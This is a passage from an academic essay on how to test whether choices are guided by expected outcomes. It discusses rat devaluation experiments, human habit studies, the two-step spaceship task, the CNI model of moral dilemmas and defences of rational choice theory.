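The percentages alone don't prove that anybody broke the principle, because as few as 28% of students might have accepted after both results, and 36% accepted when they didn't know the result. But the same students answered all three questions, at different times. Of those who accepted both after a win and after a loss, 65% declined when they didn't know the result. That is well above the 30% or so who changed their minds when Busemeyer and colleagues repeated a question, although the tasks were different.

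Tversky and Shafir thought that people look for a reason to play. After a win they can afford to lose, and after a loss they want their money back, but someone who doesn't know the result has neither reason. She also doesn't consider each result and notice that she would play either way. If that is right, the effect counts somewhat against the outcome-guidance claim, because she decides without working out what her act will lead to. The effect would also reflect a failure to plan ahead, so asking people beforehand what they would do after each result should weaken it.

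Later experiments have had mixed results in reproducing the effect. Anton Kühberger, Daniela Komunska and Josef Perner reported in 2001 that they couldn't reproduce it with gambles played twice. Ignazio Ziano and colleagues repeated two of the original problems with 890 people online in 2021 and also found no clear effect for the gamble. But they reproduced the original result for the other problem, in which students consider a cheap holiday in Hawaii just after an exam. In the original study, 54% of students who had passed and 57% of those who had failed bought the holiday, but only 32% of those who didn't know their result bought it. Another 61% of that last group paid $5 to put off the decision until they knew.

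Those percentages come from separate groups, so they are weaker evidence than they seem. As few as 11% of students might have bought the holiday whatever their result. Someone who would buy it to celebrate but not to console herself has a good reason to pay $5 to wait.

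## Testing by changing an outcome's value or its link to the act

The shopper who spends half her fruit money on apples and half on pears passes every budget test without ever comparing two bundles. Someone with enough such rules could also pass the tests that use menus and decision trees. But the outcome-guidance claim is about why the shopper buys pears, and consistent choices can't show that she buys them because she expects to enjoy eating them.

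To find out, we have to change either how much she wants to eat pears or what buying them leads to. Suppose she eats a rotten one at a friend's house and can't face pears for a month. If she buys pears to eat them, she should buy fewer on her next trip, but if she is only splitting her money in half, she will buy the usual amount. We could also leave her taste for pears alone and tell her that her housemate now eats every pear before she gets to it.

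### Whether preferences have to be in the mind

Many economists would say that this experiment is irrelevant to their theory, because they take a preference to be only a pattern in what someone chooses. Thoma (2021) defends this behavioural reading in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*. People choose from habit, impulse, duty or careful calculation, and researchers have also applied decision theory to rats and pigeons. A theorist who makes no claims about mental causes can use the same model in all these cases, provided the choices are consistent.

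The philosopher Daniel Hausman takes the mentalist view. According to Thoma, he holds that someone prefers one option to another if she judges it better after considering everything relevant, and that this judgement can explain her choice.

Thoma agrees that we want such explanations, but she doubts that the preferences in decision theory provide them. In her example, she drinks coffee one morning because she likes the taste, and tea the next because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. To fit both choices to one ranking, a model has to rank very detailed outcomes, such as drinking tea before a meeting when there is plenty of tea left and nobody around to impress. People may have no attitude to anything so detailed. They may weigh the taste of coffee against staying calm and then choose, without first forming a preference between two whole situations.

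One could answer that the full explanation is "she wanted to stay calm, and nothing outweighed that", which covers the whole situation. Thoma replies that a preference between whole situations leaves out which considerations mattered, and the explanation depends on them.

This seems right, and it helps with testing the outcome-guidance claim. The claim requires only that Thoma's wish to stay calm, and her belief that tea will keep her calmer than coffee, affect what she drinks, not that she have a detailed ranking in mind. We can test whether the wish affects her choice by cancelling the meeting, and whether the belief does by telling her that this tea has as much caffeine as the coffee.

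### Spoiling the food

Rats can't tell us why they press a lever. In 1981 the psychologists Adams and Dickinson published an experiment that addresses this problem. Its design, called *outcome devaluation*, is now the standard one and has three steps.

1. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets.
2. Away from the lever, the experimenters make the pellets unattractive. Adams and Dickinson did this by making rats ill after they had eaten some. Others let the rats eat until they are full.
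3. The rat gets the lever back, but pressing it no longer produces any pellets. The experimenters count how often it presses, and compare this with its pressing for a food that they haven't spoiled, or with the pressing of other rats.

The second step takes place away from the lever because a rat that fell ill while pressing might come to avoid the lever itself.

Experimenters withhold the food in the third step so that the rat never experiences a press followed by a disgusting pellet. If pellets still came, the bad taste could directly weaken the rat's tendency to press, even if the rat had no idea what pressing leads to. If the rat presses less from the start without any pellets, it must have learned separately that pressing brings these pellets and that they are bad, and then combined the two.

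Any rat will eventually stop pressing a lever that does nothing, so the experimenters need the comparison with unspoiled food. Moderately trained rats press less for the spoiled food, so their pressing passes the test.

### Breaking the link

Devaluation changes how much the outcome is worth. In *contingency degradation*, experimenters change how far the act brings the outcome about. We can measure this by the difference that a press makes to the chance of food:

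$$\Delta P = P(\text{food} \mid \text{press}) - P(\text{food} \mid \text{no press}).$$

Suppose a rat has a 10% chance of getting a pellet in the few seconds after it presses a lever, and no chance if it doesn't press, so $\Delta P$ is 0.1. The experimenters then add free pellets, so that the chance is 10% whether the rat presses or not, and $\Delta P$ falls to 0. Food still follows a press as often as before, so a habit that grows stronger whenever food follows a press should survive. But a rat that presses to get food no longer has a reason to press.

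In a harsher version, pressing cancels a pellet that would otherwise have come, which makes $\Delta P$ negative. Even a habit should eventually fade, because food no longer follows the act. The rat also keeps getting food, so it can learn during the test. A slow decline is therefore weaker evidence of why the rat was pressing beforehand than an immediate drop after devaluation.

In 1990 Cecilia Heyes and Dickinson turned the two interventions into criteria for explaining an animal's act by its beliefs and desires. The act must depend both on what the animal has learned about the act's effects (the belief criterion) and on how much the animal wants those effects (the desire criterion).

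*Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (Heyes and Dickinson, 1995) gives an example of behavior that fails this test. A pigeon had learned that food followed a certain visual signal, and it pecked at the signal whenever it appeared. The experimenters then withheld the food whenever the pigeon pecked. Since it pecked every time, the food stopped coming, the signal no longer predicted food, and the pigeon stopped pecking. The food then returned, and the pigeon started pecking again. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials.

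Anyone who saw only the first few pecks would have said that the pigeon pecked to get food. The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff suggested that an animal in this sort of situation might still believe that its approach brings food, because it sometimes gets some anyway. The cycle counts against this, because the pigeon went back to pecking after it had been getting food by *not* pecking.

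Allen and Bekoff also objected that nobody can test a claim about an animal's beliefs or desires in isolation. Heyes and Dickinson agree, and describe how such a test can go wrong. Dickinson and a colleague had found that making rats thirsty instead of hungry affects what they do if they have already tasted sugar water and food pellets while thirsty. Rats without that experience haven't learned what sugar water is worth to them when they are thirsty, so the switch to thirst doesn't change their desire for it. A researcher who sees these rats go on working for sugar water as before might conclude that they aren't working for the sake of it, when in fact she hasn't changed the desire she meant to change.

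Heyes and Dickinson worry more about defences that, unlike this one, lead to no new prediction. If we explain why sunflowers turn towards the light by what sunflowers want, we will explain anything that way. They think nobody should take claims about animals' purposes seriously until someone specifies when such a claim would be unacceptable.

They also warn against relying on how well an animal does in its usual surroundings, since evolution can produce behaviour there that looks intelligent but isn't guided by any expectation. We learn more by putting the animal where its acts don't have their usual results.

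An animal can meet both criteria without anything like deliberation. According to *Associative theories of goal-directed behaviour* (de Wit and Dickinson, 2009), simple associations can account for much of this behaviour, for instance when thinking of a goal calls to mind the act that has achieved it before. Such associations are enough for the outcome-guidance claim, which doesn't depend on how sophisticated the representation is.

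### Pressing for food it doesn't want

After long training, a rat often keeps pressing a lever for pellets it no longer wants. Psychologists call this pressing a *habit*, meaning that the sight of the lever triggers it directly, whether or not the rat still wants the pellets.

The outcome-guidance claim is false of these presses, although in one sense the rat still presses because of the food, since it would never have acquired the habit if pressing hadn't brought it food. A defender might say that the rat therefore still acts for consequences, but this replaces a claim about what the rat expects now with a claim about what happened to it in the past. The claim about the past may well be true, and it can be tested too, by checking whether such habits form when no reward follows the act.

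Failing the test shows only that the outcome didn't guide this act at this time. The same rat would have passed a few weeks earlier, and it may still choose where to sleep by what it expects to find there. A person's habit can also be limited to one place. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes a field experiment with stale popcorn. People with a stronger habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate more of it in a cinema, but the strength of the habit made no difference in a meeting room.

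We also can't tell from a failure alone whether the habit was strong or the planning weak. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder often do badly on devaluation tests. De Wit and colleagues cite a study in which these patients' errors were related to how well they knew what each response produced, and not to how well they knew which response went with which picture. This suggests that they had trouble planning, rather than that they formed habits too easily.

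### Five failures to create a habit

In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported that people form habits with training too. Their 31 participants pressed buttons for snacks, then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Those with one day of practice cut back on pressing for that snack, while those with three days kept pressing for it.

De Wit and colleagues tried to produce the same effect in five experiments, with 304 participants altogether.

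| People | What they worked for | Practice compared | How it lost its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Avoiding a shock to the wrist | 2 or 33 trials per signal | The experimenters disconnected the electrodes |
| 72 | Avoiding a loud noise in one ear | 4, 48 or 96 trials per picture | They removed the earpiece |
| 43 | Pictures of coins, which counted towards a prize | 32 or 160 trials per picture | They announced that the coin now cost points |
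| 64 | M&Ms and Fritos | One day or three | Participants ate their fill |
| 51 | M&Ms and popcorn | One day or three | Participants ate their fill |

None of the experiments showed that more practice made people less sensitive to the change in value. In the shock experiment, responses fell by 74% on the disconnected side and by 2% on the other. In the experiment with M&Ms and Fritos, the three-day group pressed about 8,600 times each during training and the one-day group about 1,900 times, but the loss of value affected both groups' responses about equally.

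In the three experiments with coins and snacks, the data favoured, by about 4 to 1, the hypothesis that extra practice made no difference. In the shock and noise experiments, the data didn't clearly favour either side. The result of the noise experiment was close to statistically significant ($p = 0.06$), but the people with the most practice did no worse than those with the least.

These experiments failed to create the habits researchers were hoping for, but the results mostly support the outcome-guidance claim, since people largely stopped doing what no longer got them anything they wanted. However, in both snack experiments, the experimenters made it easier to stop by telling participants every day that they didn't have to keep pressing if they didn't want any more of the food. Three days may also be far too short for a habit to form. De Wit and colleagues mention a diary study in which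 a new habit took 66 days to form on average, and as many as 254 for some people.

Four laboratories then repeated Tricomi's experiment with more than 300 people (Pool, Gera and colleagues, 2022, *Determining the effects of training duration on the behavioral expression of habitual control in humans*). They registered their main analysis in advance. In all five of their studies, longer training had no significant effect, and people cut back more on pressing for the food they had just eaten than for the other food. When they combined their results with the earlier snack studies, the effect of devaluation was 0.54 standard deviations after moderate training and 0.41 after extensive training, a difference that could easily be chance ($p = 0.23$).

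They then ran an unplanned analysis of differences between people. Participants seemed to fall into two groups, one that responded to the loss of value and one that hardly did. People with little anxiety and worry seemed to become more habitual with training, while those with a lot seemed habitual from the start. Perhaps many people form a habit within a day, and two more days add little.

### Did they still want the crisps?

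Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suggest a simpler explanation for the people who kept pressing. They may still have wanted the snack. Participants knew they didn't have to eat it straight away, so even someone who was full could sensibly collect some for later. Others may have pressed because they were bored or thought a high score would look good.

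To avoid this, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues used money and turned one of the two rewards into a loss. Of the 107 people in their analysis, 71 changed their pressing a lot. The other 36 changed it less, though most of them still changed it in the right direction. Again, the amount of training had no significant effect on how much people adjusted. In the group with three days of training, 77% adjusted strongly, compared with 56% in the group with one day, which is the opposite of what we would expect from a habit explanation.

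The people who adjusted less also tended to rate the devalued reward as more pleasant, which suggests that some of them had misunderstood the instructions. The researchers found the same connection when they reanalysed the data from Pool's laboratories, where people who kept pressing tended to be those whose liking for the snack had fallen less after eating it. The researchers found no sign that anxiety or worry mattered.

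So some of the "habits" were probably attempts to get something people wanted. But in the money experiment, the correlation between people's ratings and how much they adjusted was only 0.32, so real habits or carelessness could still explain much of the variation. A further test would be to tell some participants that they must immediately eat every snack they win. Those who were saving snacks for later should then stop pressing, while those with a habit should continue.

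Changing the link between act and outcome has been no more successful at revealing habits in people than changing the outcome's value. In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) reversed the link so that responding prevented the reward, and found no sign of habits after three days of training.

Two other methods have done better. In *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023), people trained with a phone game during their everyday lives, and those who trained for longer became less sensitive to devaluation. But repetition alone can't explain why the most engaged players were more likely to stay sensitive, despite having more practice and more rewards.

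*Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025) reports experiments in which people had to switch between two sets of responses, one of which they had practised more. When they responded within about a second, people with a lot of training were more biased towards the more practised responses than people with moderate training, but the difference was largely gone when they took two and a half to three seconds. If people form habits but can override them given a moment to think, many earlier experiments would have missed the habits because participants could take their time. It would also mean that an outcome can guide a choice when someone has three seconds to make it but not when she has one.

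### Two spaceships

In 2011 Nathaniel Daw and colleagues introduced a task that aims to measure planning without making any reward less valuable. In a version with spaceships, a player chooses between a green ship and a red one. The green ship flies to planet A 70% of the time and to planet B 30% of the time, and the red ship does the reverse. On each planet she picks one of two aliens, who may give her a coin. Each alien's chance of giving a coin changes slowly, so she has to keep learning.

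Suppose she thinks that the better alien on A pays out 40% of the time and the better one on B 60%. The ships are then worth

$$\text{green} = 0.7(0.4) + 0.3(0.6) = 0.46, \qquad \text{red} = 0.3(0.4) + 0.7(0.6) = 0.54.$$

She takes the green ship anyway, to check on A, but it lands on B and she gets a coin. If she now estimates that the better alien on B gives a coin 70% of the time, her estimated chance of a coin rises to 0.49 for green and 0.61 for red. Although she got the coin after taking the green ship, it raises her estimate for red more, because red usually goes to B. Someone who simply repeats a choice that has just earned a coin will take green again.

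| Last trip, on the green ship | A player who repeats what paid leans towards | A planner leans towards |
|---|---|---|
| Usual planet, coin | Green | Green |
| Usual planet, no coin | Red | Red |
| Unusual planet, coin | Green | Red |
| Unusual planet, no coin | Red | Green |

Only the unusual flights distinguish someone who repeats rewarded choices from someone who plans. Daw and colleagues found that people did a mixture of both. A coin generally made people more likely to choose the same option again, as repeating predicts, but the effect depended on whether the flight had been a usual one, as planning predicts. Daw and colleagues called the repeating *model-free* and the planning *model-based*, because the planner uses a model of where each choice leads.

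The model-free part doesn't seem to be a good measure of habit, though many researchers went on to treat it as one. De Wit and colleagues cite three studies in which people who planned more in the two-step task also did better on a devaluation test, while model-free choice was unrelated to how well they did. In the study with the phone game, an exploratory analysis even linked staying sensitive to devaluation to model-free choice, but not to planning.

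The planning part has problems too, because someone can produce the planner's pattern with fixed rules such as "after a coin on B, take the red ship", as Thomas Akam, Rui Costa and Peter Dayan pointed out in 2015. With enough practice, following such a rule could become a habit that requires no thought about where the ship will go.

Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare argued in 2020 that misunderstandings can cause the opposite mistake. A player who plans carefully but has the wrong idea of how the game works can look like a mixture of planner and repeater. When they explained the task more thoroughly, people's choices looked almost entirely like planning. So the original mixture may have been due more to the instructions than to habits.

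We could detect such misunderstandings by asking the player beforehand where each ship usually goes. We could detect reliance on fixed rules by changing the link between act and outcome, as Heyes and Dickinson recommend. Suppose we tell the player, just after she has won a coin on B, that the two ships have swapped routes. A planner should take the green ship on her next trip, while someone following the old rule will take the red one and probably land on A.

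## Testing whether moral judgements respond to consequences

Psychologists have also tested whether people choose by consequences when other people's lives are at stake. They usually describe a dilemma and ask what someone should do. They treat the total harm or benefit to everyone affected as the outcome, so a person can fail these tests and still be acting to achieve something else. A moral philosopher can still hold that people ought to choose by the total, whatever they answer.

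### Three reasons to divert a trolley

In the best-known dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless somebody diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Psychologists call diverting it the *utilitarian* choice and leaving it alone the *deontological* choice, meaning one that follows a moral rule about acts. But *CAN Algorithm* lists three reasons someone might divert it. They may care a lot about how many people live, care little about the rule against harming the innocent, or prefer doing something to doing nothing.

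To find out whether someone who diverts the trolley is counting lives, we have to change the number of lives at stake. Gawronski, Conway and colleagues (2020), in *On the validity of the CNI model of moral decision-making*, point out that someone who diverts the trolley to save five people might also divert it to save only one, in which case her answer would have nothing to do with the greater good. Researchers who ask only about the five-person version can't detect this, just as we can't tell whether a rat presses a lever to get food if we never spoil the food.

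People with strong psychopathic traits accept the sacrifice more often than others do. In *Beyond Trolleyology*, Gawronski and Ng (2024) think this is probably because such people mind less about causing harm, rather than because they care more about everyone's wellbeing. Refusals are ambiguous too, because someone may refuse to push the man off the footbridge either to protect him or because she just dislikes intervening. To separate these motives, Gawronski and Ng imagine that the man is already falling in front of the trolley, and that grabbing his arm would save him but leave the five to die. Someone who wants to protect him should grab his arm, while someone who just dislikes intervening will do nothing.

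### Four versions of one dilemma

*Consequences, norms, and generalized inaction in moral dilemmas* (2017) introduced the *CNI model*, which is meant to separate the three reasons. The model requires four versions of each dilemma. In one dilemma, you run a hospital, and a foreign student with an immune deficiency has caught a very contagious virus.

| Proposed act | What the virus does to others | Moral norm | Total harm and benefit |
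|---|---|---|---|
| Give her a drug that stops the virus spreading but will kill her | Kills children and old people | Forbids the act | Favours the act |
| The same | Causes stomach cramps | Forbids the act | Counts against the act |
| Take her out of quarantine for treatment at home that will save her life, though the virus may spread | Causes stomach cramps | Demands the act | Favours the act |
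| The same | Kills children and old people | Demands the act | Counts against the act |

The model has three parameters, each between 0 and 1. With probability $C$, an answer follows the total. If it doesn't, it follows the norm with probability $N$. If it follows neither, it is a refusal to act with probability $I$, so a value of $I$ above 0.5 means a general preference for inaction. The chance of a refusal in each version is therefore

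$$
\begin{aligned}
P(\text{refuse} \mid \text{forbidden, benefits greater}) &= (1-C)N + (1-C)(1-N)I\\
P(\text{refuse} \mid \text{forbidden, benefits smaller}) &= C + (1-C)N + (1-C)(1-N)I\\
P(\text{refuse} \mid \text{demanded, benefits greater}) &= (1-C)(1-N)I\\
P(\text{refuse} \mid \text{demanded, benefits smaller}) &= C + (1-C)(1-N)I.
\end{aligned}
$$

Suppose that $C = 0.3$, $N = 0.4$ and $I = 0.5$. Then $(1-C)N$ is 0.28 and $(1-C)(1-N)I$ is 0.21, which gives these rates of refusal:

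| | Benefits greater than costs | Benefits smaller than costs |
|---|---|---|
| **Norm forbids the act** | 49% | 79% |
| **Norm demands the act** | 21% | 51% |

A researcher works backwards from the rates to the parameters. Refusals rise by 30 percentage points from left to right, so $C$ is 0.3. They fall by 28 points from top to bottom, so $N$ is 0.28 divided by $1-C$, or 0.4. Dividing the 21% rate by $(1-C)(1-N)$ then gives an $I$ of 0.5.

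The trolley problem corresponds only to the top left cell. People who ignored both consequences and norms, and refused 49% of the time whatever the question, would show the same 49% refusal rate in that cell. They would also refuse 49% of the time in the other three cells, so their $C$ and $N$ would be 0.

### Eight studies of moral dilemmas

The 2017 paper reports eight main studies with 1,543 online workers in total. Each study used six basic dilemmas, each in four versions. In the table, each pair of estimates is listed in the same order as the two groups.

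| Groups compared | People | $C$ | $N$ | $I$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, women | 201 | 0.19, 0.22 | 0.15, 0.33 | 0.48, 0.56 |
| Men, women | 197 | 0.16, 0.23 | 0.26, 0.40 | 0.46, 0.53 |
| Low, high mental load | 194 | 0.21, 0.18 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.47, 0.52 |
| Low, high mental load | 194 | 0.21, 0.17 | 0.28, 0.27 | 0.46, 0.55 |
| "Is it acceptable?", "Would you do it?" | 186 | 0.20, 0.25 | 0.39, 0.33 | 0.48, 0.61 |
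| "Is it acceptable?", "Would you do it?" | 189 | 0.23, 0.22 | 0.32, 0.23 | 0.44, 0.58 |
| Low, high psychopathy | 184 | 0.25, 0.20 | 0.25, 0.12 | 0.57, 0.53 |
| Low, high psychopathy | 198 | 0.27, 0.13 | 0.36, 0.00 | 0.59, 0.53 |

$C$ was clearly above zero in every group, so the consequences affected people's answers. But it was no higher than 0.27 in any of them, so reversing the balance of costs and benefits changed the rate of refusal by at most about 27 percentage points.

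The last row also explains the puzzle about psychopathy. According to the model's equations, the high scorers should accept the harm in trolley-like dilemmas 54% of the time and the low scorers 46%. In a traditional study, the high scorers would therefore seem more utilitarian, although their $C$ is only half as large. Similarly, earlier researchers had found that people under mental load, who are busy with something else, make fewer utilitarian judgements, and concluded that weighing consequences takes effort. In the studies described here, load didn't significantly change $C$, but it made people more inclined to do nothing.

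However, a single value of $C$ hides large differences between dilemmas. The next table shows how many people in the second study of men and women chose to act in three of the six dilemmas.

| Dilemma | Forbidden, benefits greater | Forbidden, benefits smaller | Demanded, benefits greater | Demanded, benefits smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Killing a patient for his organs, or stopping a surgeon who is about to | 18% | 13% | 82% | 74% |
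| Torture | 67% | 15% | 77% | 52% |
| The infected student | 30% | 28% | 55% | 43% |

Consequences mattered very little in the transplant dilemma and a great deal in the torture dilemma. There, they made a difference of 52 points when the norm forbade the act but only 25 when it demanded the act. Under the model's equations, both differences should equal $C$. In the infected student dilemma, the difference was 2 points when the norm forbade the act and 12 when it demanded it. Averaged across all six dilemmas, the differences are 21 and 18 points, so the model fits the combined data well even though it doesn't fit some of the dilemmas.

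### Consequences that the experimenters left out

Jonathan Baron and Geoffrey Goodwin rejected the model's approach in *Consequences, norms, and inaction* (2020). They first object to treating a preference for inaction as separate from following rules. "First, do no harm" is a moral rule, and someone who follows it strictly will refuse to act in every dilemma where acting causes harm. Gawronski and colleagues accept this, but keep $N$ and $I$ apart because the two ways of following rules lead to different answers when a norm demands action. This dispute doesn't bear on whether people go by the total, since neither kind of answer depends on the total.

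To make a norm demand action, the experimenters often have the participant stop somebody else from doing harm, as with the surgeon. Baron and Goodwin's other objection is that the duty to stop him is weaker than the duty not to kill the patient yourself, and that stopping him has consequences of its own. He may be offended and retaliate, the hospital's lines of authority may weaken, and he may know something that you don't. Following the rules also sets a precedent for later cases. An answer attributed in the model to a norm, or to a dislike of acting, could therefore come from the participant weighing consequences that the experimenters didn't count.

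Baron and Goodwin asked participants which option the rules favoured, and many disagreed with the experimenters. In one dilemma, paying a ransom to guerrillas would save a journalist from beheading. The experimenters had assumed that a norm demands saving him by approving the payment. Gawronski and colleagues rechecked their data and found that changing the norm in this dilemma had made no significant difference in six of the eight studies and had the opposite of the intended effect in the other two. They now recommend leaving this dilemma out. Doing so changed whether the result was statistically significant in only one of their 24 comparisons between groups.

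Their main reply is that the model only describes patterns of answers. Someone's answers can conform to a rule without her thinking of it, so it doesn't matter whether participants would name the same norms as the experimenters. They add that the model fitted the data in 21 of 23 published studies, and that $N$ was above zero in every group except the high scorers on psychopathy in the last study.

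The good fit is weak evidence, because people who answered by tossing a coin would fit the model perfectly, with $C$ and $N$ at 0 and $I$ at 0.5. The positive values of $N$ are better evidence that the dilemmas work as intended. But if the model describes only patterns in the answers, a high $N$ doesn't show that people ignored the consequences. To test the outcome-guidance claim, we need to know what each participant expected the act to lead to, which is what Baron and Goodwin asked for.

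In a rejoinder, Baron and Goodwin (2021) focus on answers that go against both the norm and the total. They call these answers "perverse" and argue that ambiguous dilemmas cause them. In the worked example, 21% of people refuse to act when both the norm and the total favour acting, and 21% act when both are against it. Without such answers, we can't estimate all of the model's parameters. If $C$ is 1, for instance, both $N$ and $I$ drop out of the equations. Gawronski and Ng accept this limitation but object to calling the answers perverse, since some people may dislike acting or not care about morality. Baron and Goodwin suspect that psychopathy affects how people read ambiguous dilemmas. We could check this by asking participants which option they think would do more good before asking what they would do.

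### Other ways to score the same answers

The model puts $C$ before $N$, but the data don't determine this order. When Gawronski and colleagues reversed it, the estimates changed but every difference between groups kept the same direction. The *CAN algorithm* needs no order because it subtracts averages. In the worked example, people act 65% of the time when the benefits are greater and 35% when they are smaller, so $C$ is still 0.30. They act 64% of the time when a norm demands it and 36% when a norm forbids it, so the score for norms is 0.28 instead of 0.40.

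Both methods assume that forbidding norms and demanding norms are equally strong. Other researchers tested this by letting participants skip dilemmas, which allowed them to estimate the two separately. Demanding norms turned out stronger, the opposite of what Baron and Goodwin would expect. Gawronski and Ng suspect that the option to skip distorted the results, because in 74% of the skipped dilemmas the norm and the total conflict. The assumption is therefore still in doubt.

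### Refusing a safer vaccine

Long before this exchange, Baron (1994) argued in *Nonconsequentialist decisions* that people often knowingly decide against the better outcome. In Baron's examples, people prefer harmful omissions to less harmful acts, and keep the status quo when they would otherwise judge an alternative better. They base compensation for an injury on what caused it rather than on how much good the money would do. They ignore deterrence when deciding on punishments, and resist coercive reforms that they judge beneficial.

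In the most famous example, *Reluctance to vaccinate* (Ritov and Baron, 1990) found that people hesitate to vaccinate a hypothetical child if the vaccine can kill, even when the disease is much more likely to kill. They hesitated even more when told that the vaccine was dangerous only for a certain risk group, although the child's overall chance of dying from it was the same and no test could show whether the child was in that group.

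One objection is that Baron chose which outcomes count. He counted deaths, but a parent may also care about how she will feel afterwards. Sunderrajan (2021) notes in *Are actions better than inactions* that researchers often say people prefer harmful omissions to harmful acts because they regret the acts more. If regret is part of the outcome, refusing the vaccine might be the best choice for her.

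We can work out how bad the regret would have to be. Suppose the disease kills 10 in 10,000 children and the vaccine kills 5. Let a death from the disease count as 1 and a death from the vaccine as $1+r$, where $r$ is the extra regret. Refusing is better only if

$$5(1+r) > 10, \quad\text{so}\quad r > 1.$$

She would have to find the regret worse than the child's death. Some parents may feel this way, but they should still accept the vaccine once it is safe enough. If $r$ is 1.5, for example, a parent should refuse a vaccine that kills 5 in 10,000 and accept one that kills 3. A parent who refuses any vaccine that might kill, however small the risk, isn't weighing regret against the risk of death. We could also tell parents that they will never learn what caused a death, which should reduce the regret.

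The objection works less well for the reforms, because people had judged the results for themselves and still opposed them. Baron's explanation is that people overgeneralize rules that lead to good outcomes in a limited set of cases. "Don't cause harm" is usually good advice, but people still follow it when that leads to more deaths. Following such a rule resembles a rat's habit of pressing for food it no longer wants. Rewriting the rule as a ranking of outcomes wouldn't show that people use the ranking when they follow the rule.

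### Values without a price

Some people hold *protected values*, which they refuse to trade for anything else, as when someone says that you can't put a price on a human life. Earlier studies suggested that such people care less about quantities, such as how much good a forbidden act would do. Bartels and Medin (2007), in *Are Morally-Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of their Choices?*, tested this with two procedures. One gave the same result as the earlier studies, but in the other, people with protected values appeared more sensitive to quantities than people without them.

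According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Morals do not Conquer all in Decision Making*, the insensitivity appeared when the task focused people on an act that first does some harm but ultimately does more good. Suppose a woman thinks that nobody should ever wipe out a species of fish. She would refuse to destroy two species to save twenty, and would still refuse if it saved two hundred. But if she has to choose between a plan that saves twenty species and one that saves two hundred, with no harm in either, she may care about the number more than other people do.

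So her refusals in the first kind of question show that consequences don't settle this choice for her, but not that she doesn't care about them. Bartels (2008), in *Principled moral sentiment and the flexibility of moral judgment and decision making*, also studied how features of a task can shift people's attention between moral rules and consequences. The results of a test that uses only one kind of task may therefore depend as much on that task as on the person's moral views.

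### From answers to reasoning

A popular theory holds that people reach utilitarian judgements by deliberately weighing costs and benefits, and deontological ones through an automatic emotional reaction. Gawronski and Ng reviewed 67 studies with 16,532 participants and found evidence against the claim about deontological judgements. People who reflected more had a higher $C$, as the theory predicts, but reflection was more strongly linked to a higher $N$. *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* reports a similar effect when people were asked to think of reasons. So we can't assume that someone who follows a rule hasn't thought about it, or that someone who favours the option with the best overall consequences has calculated them.

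The best evidence that expectations about consequences guide moral judgements comes from four experiments with 1,100 people in Britain. When the dilemmas said the consequences "might" happen instead of "will" happen, $C$ fell, while $N$ and $I$ didn't reliably change. The consequences were the same but the act was less likely to produce them, as when experimenters weaken the link between a lever and food. This change in wording had by far the largest effect on $C$ of all the influences Gawronski and Ng reviewed.

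Two further studies tested whether people act on these judgements. American participants predicted 70 coin tosses and reported their own scores, so they could easily lie. In one study the three best scorers won 50 dollars each, and in the other a charity received 10 cents for every correct prediction. People with a high $N$ cheated less in both. But people with a high $C$ weren't more likely to lie for the charity, although lying would have done some good at no obvious cost to anyone but the researchers. Perhaps 10 cents was too little to matter to them. If so, they should become more willing to lie as the donation per correct prediction rises.

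## Deciding whether a failed prediction counts against the theory

After a failed prediction, defenders of a theory of choice typically say something like "Ten cents was too little to matter to them." That may well be true, but they could give the same excuse whenever people fail to respond to a consequence. It helps the theory only if someone then raises the donation and finds that more people lie for the charity.

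Davis (2018) argues more broadly, in *Extending behavioral economics' methodological critique of rational choice theory*, that because the theory takes transitive preferences as an axiom, evidence of intransitive preferences can only appear as an anomaly, which the theory's defenders can then disregard. Some defenders may do this, but treating transitivity as an axiom doesn't justify it. Intransitive choices conflict with the axiom, and tests are designed to find such conflicts. What matters is how defenders respond when a test finds one.

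### Five defences

| Defence | Check that could support it | Sign that it is empty |
|---|---|---|
| **Random error** | Offer the same choice again. She should usually return to what the theory predicts. | Her "errors" all go the same way. |
| **Changed tastes** | Look for the new taste in other choices, or for a cause that we can measure. | Her taste changes back whenever the theory needs it to. |
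| **False belief** | Ask what she expects before she chooses, then tell her the truth. | The choice is the only evidence of the belief, or she does the same once she knows better. |
| **Cost of thinking** | Raise the stakes, allow more time or simplify the problem. Violations should become rarer. | The cost is always just large enough. |
| **An outcome left out** | Find the same outcome in a different setting and predict a choice there. | It occurs only in the choice that it has to explain. |

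Random error makes quite definite predictions. Suppose a woman ranks A above B and B above C, but slips with probability $\varepsilon$ each time she chooses between two of them. If we offer her the same pair twice, her answers differ with probability $2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$. If we offer her each of the three pairs once, her answers form a cycle with probability

$$\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^2 + \varepsilon^2(1-\varepsilon) = \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon).$$

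So cycles should be half as common as changed answers. Busemeyer's students changed their answers about 30% of the time when they faced the same choice twice. If people slip that often on pairs like these, cycles should appear about 15% of the time, and a rate of 25% would need another explanation. Slips should also go in both directions. Someone who slips equally often on both of Allais's choices is as likely to produce the reverse of his pattern as the pattern itself, so if nearly all the violations are Allais's pattern, they aren't slips.

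Researchers can easily allow for too much error. Suppose a person chooses from each pair of three options and from all three together. Her choices can form 24 patterns, and a fixed ranking fits 6 of them. If we allow her a single slip, all 24 fit. In 18 of the patterns, her choices between pairs are transitive, so at worst she slipped when choosing from the full menu. In the other 6, her choices between pairs form a cycle, and reversing one of them makes whatever she took from the full menu rank first. Researchers therefore have to use repeated choices, not the violations they want to excuse, to estimate how often people slip.

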